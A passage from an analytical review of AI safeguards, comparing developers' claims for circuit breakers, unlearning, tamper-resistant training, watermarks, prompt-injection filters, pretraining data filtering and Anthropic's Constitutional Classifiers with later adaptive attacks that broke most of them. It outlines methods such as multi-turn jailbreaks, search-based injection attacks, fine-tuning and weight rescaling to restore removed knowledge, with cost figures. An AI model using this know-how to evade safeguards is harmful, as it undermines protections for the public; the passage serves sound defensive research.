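| Defense | Requests broken by any of six automated attacks | Requests broken by human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Cygnet | 0% (reported by its developers) | 70.4% |

Successful attacks took between 14 and 17 minutes on average. Cygnet had looked more robust than plain circuit breakers in automated tests, but human attackers broke it more often.

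Li and colleagues warn against comparing the columns too closely. The human testers could hold long conversations, but they were also more imaginative than the programs and had a different budget, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra turns alone contributed. They also didn't test the original Llama-3 with people, which would have shown how much protection the defenses added.

Most of these successes fall outside Zou and colleagues' claim, which covers only single-turn attacks. About 92% of the successes, counted over all the defenses tested, took more than one turn. But Zou and colleagues state this limit only in their paper's conclusion, and in the abstract they promise protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Ordinary chatbot users hold conversations with many turns, so the limit excludes the most natural way of attacking a chatbot. The remaining 8% or so of successes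 took one turn and would count against even the narrower claim.

The testers also complained that certain words made the model with circuit breakers produce gibberish, after which they had to restart the conversation or go back to an earlier point. Some thought this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. The 6.2% refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't fully capture the problem, because it was measured on general requests rather than on harmless conversations close to a forbidden subject. *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes separately measuring the share of harmless prompts that get garbled output, because the attack success rate doesn't count this failure.

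### Where these defenses still help

Of the defenses that Li and colleagues applied to Llama-3, circuit breakers held up best against human attackers. They also reduced the success of automated multi-turn attacks. *D-Judge* (2026) tested five such attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which succeeded 45.6% of the time on average against the ordinary model and 17.0% against the one with circuit breakers. Adding D-Judge's own defense, which rewrites replies to disrupt the feedback that the attacking program relies on, lowered the average to 3.0%. That last figure is the least certain, because D-Judge was evaluating its own defense and the results page does not indicate that the attacks were adapted to the combination.

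The evidence on whether circuit breakers resist tampering is mixed. Che and colleagues found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant of the techniques they compared, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose it as the baseline in *Deep Ignorance*. But when Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack on each model, circuit breakers hardly lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3. Che and colleagues tried to recover suppressed knowledge, whereas Hossain and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests. Ranking first in Che and colleagues' comparison also doesn't make circuit breaking a strong defense, since they concluded that attackers can easily undo even defenses built to resist tampering.

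O'Brien and colleagues found a more promising role for circuit breakers, as a supplement to filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. Circuit breaking alone quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, while filtering did not. But a filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if someone puts a document containing it into the prompt. When they supplied the abstract of a biology paper along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not, because circuit-breaker training had disrupted their processing of the whole subject. Combining the two methods also gave better protection against prompts with worked examples and against attacks on activations. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

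Probes are the closest of these defenses to commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as a way to detect misuse with little compute, often earlier than a classifier that reads the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with the threshold set to block only 0.1% of ordinary requests. The probe and a small classifier that reads the conversation together did better than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

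The combination works well because a probe and a text classifier tend to miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An attacker who adapts to both will look for prompts that both miss, so errors that were independent on one set of attacks may not be independent against that attacker.

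A probe also depends on the exact model its developers trained it on. Fine-tuning or an update can change how the model represents harmful content, and the probe may then miss it without any sign of failure. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had mostly tested probes on the model they were built for. A company that updates its models every few months would have to retest its probes each time and retrain those that no longer work.

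## What the failed evaluations had in common

Different groups used different methods to attack unlearning, tamper resistance, watermarks, detectors and circuit breakers, so each safeguard may have failed for a different reason. In the broadest single test, in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses with a small set of general methods and got past all of them.

### Twelve defenses, one kind of attacker

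Two of the twelve are meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for someone else. The defenses fall into four groups:

- Three change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective text found by automated optimisation.
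- Three retrain the model: circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are filters, separate classifiers that look for attacks in text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway.

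All the attacks follow one loop: propose an input, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. The gradient-based version targeted only RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model could use the method section of the defense's paper, got five tries per session and learned from its scores. In the search version, a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries. In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the defenses against prompt injection.

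Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against circuit breakers, 98% against RPO and 96% against MetaSecAlign, and StruQ failed in every case they tried. Three of the four filters let through at least 90% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time on one model when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

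For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues highlight that fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 1% of the time, while the search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. The 1% isn't typical, because it comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, on which only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

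As a group, people did better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, and the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because it counts all the participants as one attacker and gives the program a single run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

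Nasr and colleagues tested each defense in isolation, although companies often combine several. They mostly followed each defense's original test procedure, so their percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. They chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques. They left out systems that settle on a plan before reading untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail against those systems in most of the scenarios.

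They also set no limit on the attacker's computing power, since they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, not how much work it would take. Even with no limit, the search program needed a median of only 13 to 110 queries when it succeeded, depending on the model and the defense.

### The families side by side

The table takes one or two examples from each family and compares the developers' own test with a later one.

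| Safeguard | Claim | Developers' test | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | Jailbreaks can't extract hazardous knowledge from a served model | An existing automated search, on two questions | A search redesigned for RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | Biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%; it was 64.4% before unlearning |
| SCRUB and SPARSITY (data deletion) | The model resembles one retrained without the records | Usually one attack rule for all records | A separate decision for each record (Hayes and colleagues) | The attacker's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large |
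| TAR (tamper resistance) | Originally, fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps doesn't restore the knowledge | 28 attacks, summarised as an average | Three of the same attacks, run five times each (Qi and colleagues) | Biology accuracy rose from about 25% to over 60% in the best runs |
| SelfHash (watermark) | Long texts stay detectable after paraphrasing | Rewriters who didn't know the green lists | A paraphraser using stolen rules (Jovanović and colleagues) | Removal succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 2% for ordinary paraphrasing |
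| Retrieval (detection) | A provider can recognise paraphrases of its model's output | One round of paraphrasing | Five rounds (Sadasivan and colleagues) | Accuracy fell below about 60%, though some texts had lost content |
| Circuit breakers | Single-turn prompts fail, even unfamiliar ones | Mostly existing attacks, with 3.8% average success on Llama-3 | An attacker trained against the defense (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% success |
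| MetaSecAlign (prompt injection) | The model ignores injected instructions | Fixed attacks, with 2% success | An adaptive search (Nasr and colleagues) | 96% success |

### How the tests went wrong

A static test can't show that a defense works if its attacks also fail without the defense. On GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the fixed AgentDojo attacks never succeeded, with or without a defense, so even a defense that did nothing would have scored perfectly on the static test. The search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model. Running the static test's attacks on the undefended model is an easy way to catch this problem. Fixed attacks also explain much of the early confidence in circuit breakers, in watermarks tested with random edits, and in retrieval, which faced only one round of paraphrasing.

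Even an attack that searches for weaknesses may fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense. Dang and colleagues explained why a standard gradient-based search for jailbreaks failed on RMU. The search relies on how the loss J(g(h)) changes when the words of the prompt change, where h is the activation at the layer that RMU alters, g stands for the later layers, and J turns their output into a loss. On hazardous text, RMU trains h to be close to a large fixed vector, c·u. That vector doesn't depend on the prompt's words, so the gradient gives the search no useful direction.

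Dang and colleagues presented this as an explanation of RMU's robustness. But it describes the same problem as obfuscated gradients in image classifiers, and Łucki and colleagues found successful prompts after redesigning the search.

Testers can also give up too early. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against Data Sentinel, its scores were uniformly low at first. Partway through, it found a few inputs that partly worked and then improved quickly. If they had stopped before that point, the defense would have looked robust. Weak or badly tuned attacks also made other defenses look stronger than they were. In tests of TAR, huge first updates probably damaged the attacked model. The same problem affected tests of circuit breakers with the original embedding attack, and privacy audits of unlearning that used one loss threshold for every record.

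This error is probably easier to make with language models than with image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that words, unlike pixels, can't change smoothly, which makes gradients a poor guide for finding attacks. Testing resistance to fine-tuning is even harder, because the attacker searches over the model's weights, a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input, and because the attack has more settings that a tester can get wrong.

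Averages hid some of the most successful attacks, as balanced accuracy does in privacy audits. TAR's original average for biology covered 28 attacks. Twenty of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, so the two attacks that largely broke the defense had little effect on the average.

Even a correct average can make a defense look stronger than it is, as the human competition shows. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. If every attempt against MELON had an independent 0.4% chance, someone who made 500 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

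Some tests treated a model's failure to answer as proof that it lacked the knowledge. The WMDP benchmark usually scores a model by which of four answer letters it gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues note that a model could become unable to pick the right letter but still explain the answer in its own words. This may have happened with TAR's first released model. Privacy audits made the same mistake when they took a failed membership attack as proof of deletion. So did the original embedding test of circuit breakers, which counted garbled replies as successes for the defense. A teacher would also make this mistake by concluding that a person wrote an essay because a detector didn't flag it.

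Faulty scoring can also favor the attacker. In the attack on StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This exploits a tendency of language models, so the higher score is weak evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Rando and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a defense filters outputs with a classifier similar to the one that judges the test. The defense then gets a near-perfect score because the judge misses the same outputs as the filter.

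Finally, many safeguards protected against one kind of attack but not others. TAR and SEAM resist training on harmful data, but Kuo and colleagues got around both without any training. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model defended with SEAM, supplying the start of a reply succeeded on 20% of requests, editing the weights on 41%, and doing both on 80%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

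Other families of defenses have the same gap. RMU left the knowledge in the weights and disrupted only the activations needed to use it. Circuit breakers held up better against single messages than in conversations. Watermarks that were hard to remove by paraphrasing were easy to forge. Filters that look for suspicious wording missed injected instructions that read like ordinary office rules.

### Where the comparison with image defenses is weak

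Several developers had reported the weakness themselves. Li and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning undoes RMU, Rosati and colleagues wrote that high learning rates defeat RepNoise, and Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that TAR resists parameter-efficient fine-tuning poorly. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR as case studies partly because both papers define a threat model and describe when the defense fails. A later test that confirms such a warning does not count as breaking the defense. Still, readers can easily miss a warning if the main claim leaves it out, and Qi and colleagues say that TAR's original security claims did not emphasise the parameter-efficient attacks.

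A second difference is that defenders of language models often face a much stronger attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier is allowed to change only the picture. Rando and colleagues note that anyone allowed to retrain the classifier could simply make it inaccurate, and nobody would count that as a clever attack. Safeguards for open-weight models have to withstand this kind of access. A defense that fails against fine-tuning has failed a harder test than an image defense that fails against changes of 8/255 per pixel, so the two failure rates aren't comparable.

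One could object that language models have the easier task in another respect, since a classifier has to label every picture correctly, including similar ones, while a safe model only has to avoid certain answers. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express dangerous knowledge in many ways, and can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless. That reply seems right for general knowledge, but it is less persuasive for a narrow rule, such as never sending a particular file, where a program can check whether the model has broken it.

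Some defenses are only meant to make attacks take more effort, and a high success rate for an attacker with unlimited resources doesn't show that they fail at this. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and their data give a rough idea of the added effort. PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, and MELON raised it on GPT-5 Mini from 58 to 110. These medians understate the effort because they leave out the scenarios in which the search failed. But a program can easily make a few dozen extra queries, and PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

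The figures for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini are more encouraging. The search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. Their table doesn't establish this, but they may be right, because results vary a lot between runs of the search and the human competition showed no clear benefit for this model.

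Publication bias is harder to assess. Researchers can publish a successful attack, but weeks of failed attacks usually don't lead to a paper. If researchers attacked 40 defenses, broke 30 and published only those results, readers would see a failure rate of 100% when the true rate was 75%. The record also depends heavily on a few people. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr or both worked on the image studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020, the attacks on RMU by Łucki and colleagues, the tests of TAR and RepNoise, and the study of the twelve defenses. They are unusually skilled attackers, and they can choose targets that look weak.

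Selection also affects developers' own results, because researchers rarely publish a defense that does badly in their tests. Some published defenses therefore scored well partly by luck, and their scores would tend to drop if the tests were repeated fairly, even without better attacks.

These biases probably exaggerate the failure rate, but they can't explain the whole record. Luck doesn't raise a success rate from 2% to 96%. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every image defense they had selected at the outset, and broke all thirteen. Other groups, including Kuo and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, and Schwinn and Geisler, reached similar conclusions about language models. The record lacks a comparable study of language-model defenses that draws its sample by a fixed rule and reports every failed attack.

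### Which safeguards fit the whole pattern

The pattern from image classifiers had four steps: developers claimed robustness under some threat model, they supported the claim with weak tests, someone designed an adaptive attack within that threat model, and the protection collapsed. Circuit breakers fit all four, since an attacker using only prompts defeated them completely. So do StruQ, MetaSecAlign and RPO. RepNoise and the original version of TAR also fit, though attackers hardly had to adapt, because rerunning the developers' own attacks a few more times was enough. TAR's revised claim, which Tamirisa and colleagues limit to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, has exceptions but hasn't collapsed.

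The attack on RMU that stayed closest to RMU's threat model changed only the prompt, although finding that prompt required access to the weights. It recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The more dramatic results, such as recovery after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, fall outside the threat model.

Unlearning for data deletion fits the first three steps only loosely, because most developers stated no threat model. It doesn't fit the fourth, because SCRUB and SPARSITY remained partly effective under the stronger audit.

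Green-list watermarks fit the pattern if we assume the attacker knows the design but not the key, as is standard in computer security. SynthID-Text doesn't fit it, because its developers didn't claim it could withstand such an attacker.

Of the defense families, detectors have the most mixed results. RADAR collapsed against an existing humanizer that wasn't designed to attack it. The case against retrieval is less clear, because some of the paraphrases it missed may have lost the original content. The two commercial detectors missed nearly all humanized abstracts, but they produced few false positives in the same test, as their vendors claimed.

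## Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning, refusal training and tamper-resistant training all start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. If they only suppress that knowledge, an attacker can restore it with data that doesn't contain it, such as the ten harmless examples that restored most of what RMU had suppressed. If the model never learned the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes text containing the knowledge and enough training for the model to absorb it.

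Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering its pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns.

### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything. They wanted to keep out the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover. Their filter has two stages:

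1. A language model extracts key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searches every training document for these terms and keeps those with fewer than two, which are about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to contain hazardous biology.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute that went into training the model. A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more key terms. It removes more harmless text but misses less of the hazardous text. Neither version noticeably lowered scores outside biology.

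O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and their unfiltered model reached only about 50%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

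O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models held up better than models with circuit breakers, and the researchers put the gain over earlier defenses at more than tenfold. The developers' own test was unusually demanding, since it was the longest attack in their comparison of published fine-tuning tests.

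A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous documents supplied in its prompt. Circuit breakers prevent this, but not if the attacker also fine-tunes the model. Filtering also seems to work against only some harms. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts, but not to become rude or willing to comply with harmful requests.

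### Steps and dollars

Ten thousand steps is far more than the several hundred that earlier defenses withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues say it is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported to estimate that one full 10,000-step attack takes close to 10 GPU-hours, or $50 at $5 per hour. They conclude that someone who already has suitable data could reverse the safeguard for under $100. They did not run this attack, and they assume that it recovers the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted an attack of that length.

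A rough calculation supports the price. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

A current data-centre GPU running at about a third of its peak speed performs 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the attack takes a little over 10 hours. Each step takes about four seconds and costs half a cent. A defense that lasts 300 steps costs an attacker $1.50, and one that lasts 10,000 steps costs $50. The second defense lasts more than 30 times as long, but neither price would deter anyone able to fine-tune a model.

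Dollar figures can mislead too, because these models are small. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. If that ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, reversing the filter would cost about $55,000.

### What recovery cost in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how the cost changes with the size of protein language models. These models treat a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids, and learn by filling in missing letters. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers of biological models already leave viral data out of the training set.

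Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. At the paper's rate of $4 per GPU-hour, catching up on the letter-filling task cost about $1 for the model with 150 million parameters, $14 to $15 at 650 million and $47 to $79 at 3 billion.

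The largest of these models has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recovery cost at least 30 times as much. Larger models learned faster per step, but they had more to catch up on because their unfiltered counterparts had gained more from the viral data. The share of the training tokens needed for recovery therefore rose with model size. In language models, however, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that larger models needed a smaller share. The $55,000 estimate could be too high or too low.

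Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests for predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33% on another. A filter can't remove everything relevant to a subject, because a model can learn part of it from related subjects.

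### The price of the data

Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for viral proteins, since most sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues expect data to become the main obstacle for bioweapons. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that a good fine-tuning set could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. At that price, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation.

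That estimate is uncertain. The $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the biology forget set consists of existing papers. A dangerous collection might be much harder to assemble than this harmless substitute, but O'Brien and colleagues say that little is known about how the effort spent on such a collection relates to its usefulness for fine-tuning.

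Still, the main practical difference between filtering and the earlier defenses is that the attacker needs data containing the missing knowledge. This matters most if the knowledge is scattered over thousands of sources or known to few people. If a handful of public papers contain it, the attacker can paste them into the prompt or read them.

### The same model with different weights

Another group has since tested the released Deep Ignorance models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the work on RepNoise, showed that a model that lacks some information need not be slow to learn it, because the speed of learning also depends on how the weights are scaled.

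A language model computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, the products and the model's output stay the same, but the model learns differently. Suppose a query and a key are both 2, so their product is 4. After rescaling, they are 16 and 0.25. The gradient for the key is proportional to the query, so a training step changes the key 8 times as much as before. A change of a given size in the key also has 8 times the effect on the product. The training step therefore changes the product 64 times as much as before through the key, and 1/64 as much through the query.

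Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned rescaled and ordinary versions of the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology, using 293 updates and three runs each:

| Model | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

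Rescaling takes one pass over the weights and requires no training. It made the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training data, and also made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance after accounting for scaling.

The experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. A model can do well on its training data by memorising answers, so the held-out results matter more. On those, the filtered model that was rescaled to learn faster still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. Scores varied by two to five points between runs, so it is uncertain whether that gap is real. An attacker could also rescale the unfiltered model, so the fairest comparison would use the best scaling for each. The attack was also far shorter than the original one, and the mathematical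 argument holds exactly only for plain gradient descent, while many fine-tuning programs use other optimizers.

The test does show that an attacker can speed up relearning in a way that O'Brien and colleagues didn't try. Rosati and colleagues also built an artificial model whose output contains no information about the right answers, but which learns them in a single step. Its final layer always gives the same output, but the layers below still compute useful features. Showing that information is missing therefore doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

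### Filtering words and training against them

Filtering whole documents is crude, because a page about vegetable farming may contain one sentence on disease. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. A classifier marks the hazardous tokens, and the training program ignores the model's predictions for them. In one version, it also replaces the tokens with a placeholder. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by removing medical knowledge while trying to preserve knowledge of biology.

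For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering gave the largest model a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that an unfiltered model would perform as poorly on medical text with 1/7,000 of the training compute. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30 times. These figures measure how poorly the model performs before an attack, not how hard it is to attack. In fine-tuning, the largest model with placeholders needed only 13 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with RMU. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few samples that a filter misses.

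Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further by training the model against the removed text. They filter out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of them. Gradient ascent often damages a finished model, but here ordinary training continues in between and can repair useful abilities. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one in predicting such papers:

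| Method, at about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering followed by RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression had only a threefold advantage over document filtering at 113 million parameters, so it may work better in larger models. The gain also extended beyond the papers to medical questions, on which the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack.

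The compute required is tiny in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. By the same calculation as before, 2.09 million tokens would take one GPU about 40 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for filtering alone. These token counts can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi's models are smaller and their test measures how well the models predict medical text. A model may get better at that partly by picking up the style of the papers.

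### Knowledge in removable parts

A developer who filters out virology also takes it away from vaccine researchers, and training a separate model for them costs as much as the first. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose to train one model with removable parts, a method they call GRAM. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer's main block, so that the output is

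h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ·Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ the main block, each other Eᵢ a module, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. Text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Much of the knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can delete it before publishing the weights or keep it for trusted users.

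In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module for a subject had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. One training run produced five combinations of abilities, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, models with deleted modules regained about as much of the missing knowledge as filtered models did. Roland and colleagues say this test represents a limited adversary, and they expect fine-tuning on more data to restore part of the knowledge.

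*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method, SGTM, that confines knowledge of a subject to designated weights. Labeling errors weaken it less than they weaken filtering. Hazardous text that the classifier misses still mostly updates the designated weights, so deleting those weights removes much of what the model learned from that text.

### An exception or a higher price

Document filtering has the strongest evidence from researchers who did not propose it. Rosati and colleagues attacked the released Deep Ignorance models, and Maiwald and colleagues tested document filtering in their own models. Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt token filtering as a comparison for DETER and confirmed that it beats document filtering, though by a modest factor. The results for DETER, GRAM and SGTM come from the people who proposed them.

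Document filtering only partly fits the pattern of broken defenses. O'Brien and colleagues tested it with long attacks and reported its main weaknesses themselves, and a second party's attack on their models reduced the advantage without clearly removing it. But the protein models recovered almost fully for less than $80, and nothing suggests that a filtered language model would resist indefinitely against someone with the right text. Filtering is better seen as making the same break harder. The attack needs little extra computation at the sizes tested, so the protection depends mainly on how hard the missing knowledge is to find elsewhere. A developer can't make the break harder by training the model differently, and it becomes easier for everyone once somebody publishes a good dataset or a restored copy of the model.

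## Classifiers and restricted agents that withstood longer attack

A company that serves its model, unlike one that publishes the weights, can run other programs alongside it, watch for suspicious use and change its defenses at any time. Paid attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to break one such defense, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Another system, CaMeL, is designed for agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf. It limits what an attacker can achieve even after fooling the model.

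### Written rules and two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that each get past a safeguard for nearly every forbidden request in a field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, so a method that works reliably would help them much more than an occasional leak.

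Their safeguard consists of two classifiers, which they build as follows:

1. They write a constitution, a list in plain language of permitted and restricted content. For chemistry, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and restricts purifying certain dangerous ones.
2. A language model without safeguards writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Software then translates and rephrases them and combines them with known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks.
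3. They fine-tune two language models on these examples and on a large stock of harmless text. One learns to judge prompts and the other to judge replies.

The output classifier has to work while the reply is still being written. After each token t it gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off when the score passes a threshold. In training, the prediction that counts is

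p(t) = (1 − ω)·s(t) + ω·max(s(1), …, s(t))

where ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction at the third token is 0.2 when ω is 0 and 0.8 when ω is 1. The highest score so far matches real use, because a system that has cut off a reply can't take the decision back. Sharma and colleagues start with the plain score because the maximum can make training unstable.

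### The bounty and the version people could use

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bounty program on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. The participants knew how the system was built and had to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

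A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as those answers. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the detail of those from the model without safeguards, the best report succeeded on five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

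The prototype therefore leaked a good deal of information, but not reliably. To show why this matters, Sharma and colleagues consider a process with many steps and assume that the attacker gets a detailed answer for each step 60% of the time. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all the details is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only a rough estimate, because real steps aren't independent and an attacker can look up some of them elsewhere.

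They also believe that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a programming error, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier wasn't at fault, but a real attacker could still have used the error.

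The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7% more computation than running the model alone. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But this test was automated and used a fixed set of attacks, whereas people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model, and a participant found a universal jailbreak.

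### The successor

In further tests of the two-classifier design, Anthropic found that some harmful replies looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three new designs. The first uses one classifier that evaluates the reply together with the prompt. The second puts a smaller classifier in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the third, a probe on the model's activations screens traffic first and passes on about 5.5% of it.

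Paid testers attacked all four designs with eight target questions. The table counts as serious any attack that answered more than five of them at half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
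| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
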